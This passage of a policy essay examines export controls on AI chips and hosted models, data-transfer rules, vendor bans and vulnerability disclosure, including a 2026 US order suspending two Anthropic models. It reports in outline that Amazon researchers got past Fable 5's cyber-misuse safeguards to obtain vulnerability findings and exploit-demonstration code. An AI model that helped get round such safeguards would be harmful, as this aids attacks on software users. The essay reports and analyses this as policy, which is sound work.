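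The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a licence for the chips themselves if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran.

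"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them, whereas developers of leading models use many thousands. The limit is also low compared with what Washington has allowed China to buy outright. Reuters reports that several Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

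An operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator also needs a separate licence if it imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge each application individually.

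Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that online shops and social networks show their users, are exempt. BIS considers them harmless to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator will need to know what its customers are computing as well as who they are.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to other countries. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Chip designers in some countries will find it harder to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

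BIS used its powers under the 2018 act to impose these measures without first seeking public comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

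Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two weeks after the rule took effect, links the dispute over such controls to the prospect of AI systems building their own successors. Anthropic and others who want strict controls think such systems could give the leading country a decisive advantage, and that the United States should therefore use its lead in computing power while it lasts. They add that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, expected more gradual progress and argued that strict controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Rhodium expects Washington to settle somewhere between these positions.

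### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against AI models that were already on the market, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending their own systems.

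Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the findings.

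On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

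Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that recalling models over such weaknesses would stop almost all new releases across the industry, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

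In its technical defence, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the restriction denied China little that it did not already have. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its comparison covers only what Amazon reported. It does not show what a more determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5, or what Mythos 5 could do with fewer safeguards.

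On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

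### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government relied on the 2018 act and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who explains a restricted chip design to a Chinese colleague in California may therefore need a licence.

Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only the answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* that makes this point, and BIS had long taken a similar view. According to Wiley, it repeatedly advised companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

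The government could reply that an answer may contain controlled technology, such as working code for a cyberattack. This is a reasonable argument for restricting particular answers, but a less convincing one for requiring a licence for every conversation with a foreigner, since most such conversations have nothing to do with security.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a court to stop. In late July, Rasser still described the question as unsettled. The November rule does not settle it, because it regulates the chips in data centres and leaves much of BIS's earlier position on hosted software in place. It also formally removes the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. No standing rule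 therefore clearly covers foreign use of an American chatbot, although the government stopped such use for 18 days without one.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Rasser objects mainly to the procedure. He wants Congress to create an agency that would test claims about dangerous models and could choose milder remedies than a worldwide shutdown. He would want the same process even if the government's technical case were sound, because in June the outcome depended on which technology company officials believed.

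### Models that anyone can download

A company can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Copies may be on thousands of computers within days. Users can remove the safeguards through further training, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model or revoke their access.

American export rules also generally exempt published software. An open-weight model is in roughly the same position as the encryption program PGP in the 1990s, except that running a large model takes a lot of computing power, which leaves the government some influence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because developers need them to train a powerful model and users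 need them to run it on a large scale.

A government could also restrict a model before its developer publishes it, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. Moonshot, which is based in China, publishes the weights of its leading models. A licence requirement for American open-weight models would not cover Moonshot's, and might make users in other countries more dependent on Chinese models.

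### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Three months before the June order, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two were in dispute over the limits on military use that had already led to the loss of the company's government contracts. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions beyond those set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department.

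The government relied on procurement laws that let officials exclude suppliers when they see a risk of sabotage or tampering. These laws seem better suited to a foreign manufacturer that might hide a flaw in its equipment than to an American company that openly refuses a contract term. The government argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was itself a danger, because a supplier that disapproved of an operation might change or disable a system that soldiers relied on. On this view, elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and a private company should not have a veto.

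Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. The continued use of Claude in the war with Iran also makes the danger look less urgent than officials claimed. But Claude had no immediate replacement, which supports the Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier it could not command.

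In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The two designations rest on different laws, so a court can strike down one while the other remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

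The appeals court's reasoning could apply to companies other than Anthropic, because any company that hosts or updates a model can influence it. If that influence is enough to make a supplier a risk, the government could use the same power against other AI companies that try to set conditions on military use.

In March the Pentagon considered Anthropic's models too risky for American military contractors, and in June the Commerce Department considered them too powerful for foreigners. Both could be true, but together the measures would have deprived the company of customers at home and abroad. Rasser notes that some people saw the June order as retaliation too, though his own argument does not depend on that view.

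### China's controls and self-reliance

China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the United States began restricting its access to them. A 2014 national plan, backed by government money, set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030. American controls have since strengthened the case for that policy. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 fits the policy too, since every American chip that a Chinese company buys takes an order away from a domestic manufacturer.

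China also uses competition law. In 2020 its market regulator required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy up to a year's supply of its chips, and in September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms. The Congressional Research Service warns that such conditions may conflict with American export controls, so a company could struggle to comply with both.

More recently, Beijing has tried to keep its own AI technology from leaving the country. It ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that Chinese entrepreneurs founded and later moved to Singapore. Evidently, a Chinese start-up cannot escape Beijing's control just by moving its headquarters. Draft rules that followed in October 2026 would expand the government's oversight of cross-border technology transfers and licensing, according to *China targets AI technology exports with new controls*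 (Cabral, 2026).

These measures seem meant more to stop technology and engineers going to a rival than to control any particular weapon. China also draws the line between safe and sensitive AI differently. Since 2020 it has restricted exports of algorithms that recommend content to individual users, whereas BIS exempts recommender systems from its new rule because it sees no comparable threat in them.

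### Sovereign AI in Europe

European governments control few chokepoints in AI, apart from Dutch chip-making machines, and worry more about being cut off. They therefore want "sovereign AI", meaning enough models, data centres and suppliers under their own control to manage without foreign ones. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models. The fund is mainly a subsidy, and most of the chips will still have to come from American companies.

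In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) attributes the push for sovereignty partly to the growing ties between AI companies and the armed forces. Governments find it harder to trust a foreign supplier that also works closely with another country's military. Two months after the paper appeared, European users lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a letter from the US government.

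Bego thinks higher defence spending could help smaller AI industries in Europe grow. In the meantime, governments may have to pay more for less mature products and could end up with national systems that do not work together.

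## Intervention in data and cyberspace

Data is harder to ration than chips. A government that controls the sale of chips can limit how many a rival gets, because every extra chip has to come from a factory. But a broker who sells a file of phone locations still has the file, and the buyer can easily copy it for others. Once a copy reaches a rival state, nobody can take it back, so data controls have to work before the first transfer. Most of them regulate who may buy, store or handle the data.

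Intervention in cyberspace is difficult because friends and enemies use the same software. One operating system may run in hospitals, banks and army headquarters all over the world, and a flaw in it exposes all of them. A government that finds such a flaw can have it repaired, which protects its rivals too, or keep it secret for an attack, which leaves its own citizens exposed. Export controls help little because a rival can discover the flaw independently.

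### What rivals can do with personal data

An enemy can use location data to find soldiers, just as an American contractor used it to trace them to the cement factory in Syria. Sometimes the data is free. In 2018 people noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of American bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

Financial and health records are useful for espionage because they reveal who is in debt, ill or hiding something, and so might be open to bribery or blackmail. Datasets also reveal more when combined. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of about 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. An intelligence service with those files could compare them with travel or phone records to work out which embassy employees are spies.

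Bulk data can also train AI models. A developer may want millions of faces, voices or genomes without caring whose they are, so removing the names does not make a dataset harmless. Modern cars also collect bulk data, as their cameras, microphones and positioning systems record the streets and buildings they pass.

Some of this information, such as a patrol's position, may be useless the next day, but a person's genome stays valid for life and also reveals something about their relatives.

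### The American rule on bulk data

The main US control is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule that took effect on 8 April 2025. It limits transfers of such data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies and people tied to them. The department's overview, *Data Security*, describes the rule as "effectively export controls".

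The rule applies once an American firm transfers more than a set amount of data over 12 months, even if it has encrypted the data or removed the names.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
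| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers, such as names linked to social security numbers | 100,000 people |
| Data marketed as being about government staff, or locations at listed government sites | Any amount |

Above these limits, Americans may not sell data to the six countries or give them access to genetic and similar molecular data. Supplier contracts, employment and investments that bring influence over a company are still legal if the American side meets government security requirements. For example, a hospital group could hire a Chinese contractor to maintain its billing system if it kept patient records out of the contractor's reach. Ordinary banking, telecommunications and drug approvals are exempt.

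Resale is the rule's obvious weak point. An American broker may still sell to a buyer in Singapore, for example, if the buyer promises by contract not to pass the data on to one of the six countries. This promise is hard to check, because a copied file looks the same as the original and copying removes nothing from the seller's records. The rule also does little about data collection inside the United States, where a rival could buy through a front company.

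*Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* relies mostly on intelligence assessments and reports to Congress for evidence of harm. For example, a partly declassified 2020 assessment warned that adversaries were "increasing their ability to analyze and manipulate large quantities of personal information". These documents describe capabilities and intentions but do not trace any particular attack to legally purchased data.

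Such data was easy to buy. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a person. US Central Command reported in a reply to Senator Wyden that adversaries had used commercial location data against its personnel. Wyden released the reply in 2026, after the rule had taken effect, but the command did not say when or where the adversaries got the data, so the reply does not show whether the rule works.

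A rule about sales also cannot prevent theft. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with stealing the personal data of about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Supporters of the rule can reply that theft takes skill and may lead to criminal charges, whereas until 2025 buying data usually involved neither. This is a fair argument for closing the legal market, though the benefit is smaller if China already holds much of the data.

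### TikTok and connected cars

A foreign company that runs an app or a car's software collects data through its product, so it does not need to buy it. The United States has dealt with this by restricting who may own or supply such products.

A US law passed in April 2024 barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by January 2025. The app had about 170 million American users, and the US government feared that Beijing could demand their data or secretly change what they saw. In 2022 ByteDance had admitted that employees used the app's data to track journalists while looking for the source of a leak. This showed that employees could misuse the data, but not that the Chinese state had ordered them to. The government conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to alter content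 in the United States.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. It relied on the danger from data collection and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have justified the law. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of American users' data to a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15 per cent.

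ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. The law forbids continued cooperation over the algorithm, and some members of Congress questioned whether this arrangement complies. The arrangement seems better suited to protecting stored data than to removing ByteDance's influence over the product.

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles is stricter. It bans passenger cars whose communication or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027, and extends the ban to communication hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States at all, even if they build them there.

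Officials worried that these cars could send detailed recordings of American roads and military sites to China, and that someone who controlled the software might disable many cars at once. Very few Chinese-brand cars were on American roads, so the department had no record of such attacks to cite. It based its argument on what the technology can do and on Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the state. This argument supports acting before the country comes to depend on the technology, as with phone networks, but it also makes it hard to measure how much harm the ban prevents.

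### China's data laws

China restricted data from cars in 2021. Its armed forces reportedly barred Teslas from military compounds that year because of their cameras, and new rules classed vehicle data about military areas as "important data", which companies may not send abroad without an official review.

The broader basis for these reviews is the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It sorts data by the damage its misuse could do to the country. The tightest controls apply to "core data", which concerns national security and the main parts of the economy. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without government permission. An American company with servers in Shanghai may therefore be unable to obey both a US court order and Chinese law.

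The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews some data transfers abroad before they happen. Since March 2024 a typical company has needed a review to send abroad important data, personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Beijing raised the thresholds to these levels after foreign businesses complained about costs and delays.

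The American rule names six countries, whereas China's reviews apply whatever the destination. The reviews also cover industrial and geographical data, which the American rule doesn't cover because that data isn't about people. "Important data" is a vague category, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

Beijing published even less evidence of harm than Washington. In July 2021, the regulator opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after it sold shares in New York. A year later, the regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It said the company's handling of data had seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret on national-security grounds. Outsiders cannot tell whether Didi had exposed sensitive locations or merely listed abroad without permission.

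### Bans on foreign vendors

Network equipment and security software raise the same worry about ownership, but their makers also update them regularly. A product that is safe when bought could therefore become dangerous later, so inspecting it provides only limited assurance.

From 2010, Britain inspected Huawei's equipment at a centre that Huawei paid for and British officials supervised. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering. British officials blamed poor work and said they did not believe the Chinese state was responsible. After American export controls cut Huawei off from its usual chips, officials thought they could no longer vouch for equipment built with unfamiliar replacements, so Britain ordered the company's removal from its 5G networks in 2020.

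In 2018 the United States passed a law barring its agencies from buying Huawei equipment, and in 2022 it stopped approving new Huawei models for sale. Congress also agreed to pay small phone companies to replace Huawei equipment they had already installed, and the cost rose from $1.9 billion to almost $5 billion.

The case against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, rested on its software's access to users' files. An antivirus program has to inspect almost every file on a computer and can send suspicious ones to its maker. Kaspersky acknowledged that in 2014 its software had copied secret American hacking tools from the home computer of a National Security Agency (NSA) employee, who had taken them home against the rules. The company said it deleted the files and gave them to nobody. The American press reported that Russian spies had used the software to find the tools.

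The US government removed Kaspersky's software from federal computers in 2017 and banned its sale to everyone else in the country in 2024. As Kaspersky left the market, it replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another firm's antivirus, which surprised some of them. The replacement was harmless as far as anyone knows, but it showed how much control an update channel gives a software company over its customers' computers.

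Banning a vendor cannot keep out attackers who break in through another company's equipment. According to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are positioning themselves inside critical American networks for future attacks. One such Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, worked partly through outdated routers from the American companies Cisco and Netgear. A ban removes one way in, but the country still depends on its remaining suppliers to find and fix flaws in their products quickly.

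### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and has therefore had no days to repair. *After the Flood*, an article by Daniel and Jason Healey (2026), describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of such flaws. Some were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the affected companies.

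The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose the security flaws it discovers or keep them secret. An agency that discovers a new flaw submits it to the process, and a board from ten departments and agencies weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely a rival is to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or military operations. The board also considers the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if the secret gets out. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

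The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had previously kept secret, according to an official report. The report did not say how many remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the preference for disclosure is. Agreements with foreign partners or other suppliers can also limit what the board may disclose.

Much depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. If the chance of that is r each year, the chance that a secret survives n years is (1 − r) to the power n. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study of about 200 exploits for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. At that rate, about 75 per cent of the secrets would last five years. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in the same year, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, only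 about a third would last five years.

Neither figure measures the danger directly, and the true rates could well be higher, because a rival that finds a flaw will usually keep it secret.

China's rule gives its government an advantage by requiring private companies to report flaws, whereas the American process covers flaws that the government finds or acquires itself. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A repair often takes longer, so the ministry may learn of flaws while they can still be exploited. Researchers generally have to wait for a repair before publishing, and they may not give details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

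In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world, and told the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because the company had not promptly informed the authorities. Microsoft has suggested that China's rule requiring companies to report such flaws to the government probably contributed to greater use of unknown flaws by Chinese state hackers. The timing makes this plausible, but Microsoft inferred it from the attacks it saw, and the rule also helps Chinese officials protect their own networks.

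### WannaCry and NotPetya

Secret hacking tools can also leak. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and the agency used it for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. After learning of the tool's theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

In May 2017 attackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked users' files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

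NotPetya followed in June. It used the same tool, among others, and reached its first victims through a Ukrainian accounting program. Western governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies such as the Danish shipping group Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

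Critics of stockpiling see these attacks as its natural result, since a tool made for American spies disrupted an ally's hospitals. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Defenders point out that Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and that many victims were affected because they had not installed it. They can also cite Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme without an air strike.

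Both arguments have some force, but earlier disclosure would have given organisations years, rather than weeks, to install the fix. An intelligence agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret therefore has to consider that others might steal it as well as rediscover it, and the agency is likely to underestimate the risk of theft.

### How AI changes the choice

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, a share that has barely changed, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as in 2025.

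The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise finds that AI is measurably speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that the flaws AI finds tend to be more serious and are more likely to let an outsider run programs on the victim's computer.

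This weakens the case for secrecy. If AI raised the chance of rediscovery to 50 per cent a year, only about 3 per cent of secrets would last five years. Daniel argues that the growing number of new flaws requires changes to the equities process, and a board that debates flaws one at a time would struggle with thousands of them. However, AI could also weaken the case for disclosure, because repairing a flaw disarms a rival when flaws are scarce but achieves less if AI can always find another. Which effect is stronger depends on whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers find new ones.

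So far repairs are lagging. Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a VulnCheck count cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the signatories sell both the AI models and the defences, but their concern seems reasonable given the ledger.

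AI companies have responded by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic put limits on Mythos 5, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and initially kept Astra's most powerful functions for trusted testers. This gives defenders a head start only until a rival's model catches up. It also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, unless the government steps in, as it did in June with the order against Anthropic's models.

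The White House announced a programme called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate the repairs. It is meant to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws found by AI (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

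Schlangen (2026) warns in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides When the Affected Vendor Is Told?* that if federal officials receive reports under Gold Eagle before the software's maker does, they will have advance knowledge of working flaws, much as China's ministry does. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI's disclosure plan instead lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first.

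Officials have an interest in attack as well as defence. Bearman (2026) argues in *AI-Cyber Operations* that the United States should lead in using AI for cyber operations, with safeguards that government and industry create together. A government with that aim has a reason to want the companies' discoveries early.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

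A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to deal with than a flaw in Windows, because no single company can issue a repair and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another. Switching also does not protect old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could decrypt it.

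The replacements are new "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newly found weaknesses do not affect these standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government had already moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. The two companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

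Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes these attacks, which did not affect any system in use. The company appears to publish its findings unless they could be exploited, in which case it goes to the government.

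*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing order in which the public learned about the December findings. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack, which independent cryptographers considered impractical, on two of the post-quantum standards. On Wednesday, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Otto's report that day linked the warning to Monday's papers, but the companies said on Saturday that the two were unrelated. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had meanwhile told people to assume that the danger covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used methods. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. The price of Bitcoin,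 which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Telling the government first was reasonable because it runs some of the most sensitive systems and can warn other operators, and because publishing the method would have helped attackers before anyone could respond. The NSA's public call to upgrade suggests that it gave real weight to defence, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have kept quiet. British officials confirmed the discovery within about a day, and both they and their American counterparts saw no immediate threat.

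Still, the US government knew about weaknesses in systems used around the world before most of the people who rely on them did. The companies are keeping the dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long that advantage lasted. The knowledge was useful to the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. No public evidence shows that it used the weaknesses to spy, but foreign governments have only the agency's word that it did not.

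China requires companies to report software flaws, while Anthropic and OpenAI came forward under a voluntary accord that they and four other companies signed with the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the accord on 5 December when he called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to national security. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because they had seen in June that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon.

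It is unclear how long the method will stay secret. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, but they have not said whether these were the same ones. They warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. If a laboratory in another country discovers the method, that country's government will be able to read any vulnerable traffic it has already recorded.

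## The case against wide intervention: cost, error and lost expertise

Critics of wide intervention accept that some sales to a rival are dangerous enough to stop. In *Export Controls*, the trade economist Bown (2020) grants that a control can be the best available policy because it tackles the danger at its source, but warns that governments can also misuse controls to enrich their own country at others' expense. The critics object mainly to breadth. They think governments restrict too much, often choose the wrong things to restrict, and weaken the companies whose technology they need.

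### Private competence and state control

The US government learned about the weaknesses in internet cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell it. Armed forces depend on private experts in much the same way for military AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that this dependence forces governments to trade off expertise against control. The most capable firms are also the hardest to control, and they may refuse to build what the armed forces want or may sell it to a rival. Strict control reduces these risks but interferes with the independent expertise that made the firms useful.

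Johansen and Kruck distinguish four modes of control. A government can build up its own capacity or make rules for private firms, and it can do either through command or cooperation. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable and favours light rules, while strong competition with another power favours command.

| Mode of control | What the government does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | US policy on autonomous weapons |
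|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its resources with those of private firms | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Relies on voluntary codes and flexible contracts | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Develops its own expertise so that it needs firms less | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
| Hard regulation | Buys from firms but sets binding rules and punishes breaches | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

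The last column comes from their history of American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI was advancing slowly. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked with universities and companies, with mixed results.

In the 2000s the number of AI patents filed each year almost tripled, and officials mostly let companies set their own rules. The Army relied heavily on Boeing to develop Future Combat Systems, a network of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The programme depended on unrealistic leaps in technology, Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee it, and the Army eventually cancelled it.

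By 2015 the American lead in defence spending had shrunk to less than four to one. The Pentagon spent more on its own research and in 2018 opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but it struggled to compete with private employers for talent. The Navy changed its requirements for a new combat drone so often that the project ended up producing a refuelling aircraft. In the early 2020s the government turned back to private firms, this time with stricter rules. It restricted chip exports, stopped its agencies from buying Chinese drones and drew up a list of approved models.

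This account fits the record better than party politics does. The hands-off approach continued from George W. Bush into Barack Obama's first term, and the attempt to build expertise inside the government peaked under Donald Trump. But the account covers only one country and four periods, and the third period fits only if technological change slowed in the mid-2010s. Johansen and Kruck infer a slowdown mainly from flat patent counts. Yet in those years researchers also developed AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

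Johansen and Kruck warn that hard regulation could make software companies and start-ups more like traditional arms makers, which innovate for a single customer. They do not measure how much this would reduce innovation. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows one way that could happen, since it barred the company's foreign employees from using its newest models.

Light control has failed too, as the Army found with Boeing. Elected governments, unlike companies, must also answer for the use of force, so a government might reasonably accept somewhat worse technology in return for more control. Johansen and Kruck themselves count the loss of democratic control among the dangers of relying on private experts. Their theory shows that control has drawbacks, but not that these currently outweigh the benefits in the United States.

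### Choosing the wrong technologies

The cost of intervention is easier to justify if officials restrict only the technologies that matter. Officials often failed to identify these during the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s, when government, universities and industry published dozens of lists of critical technologies. A federal panel set up in 1990 to decide what was critical gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry.

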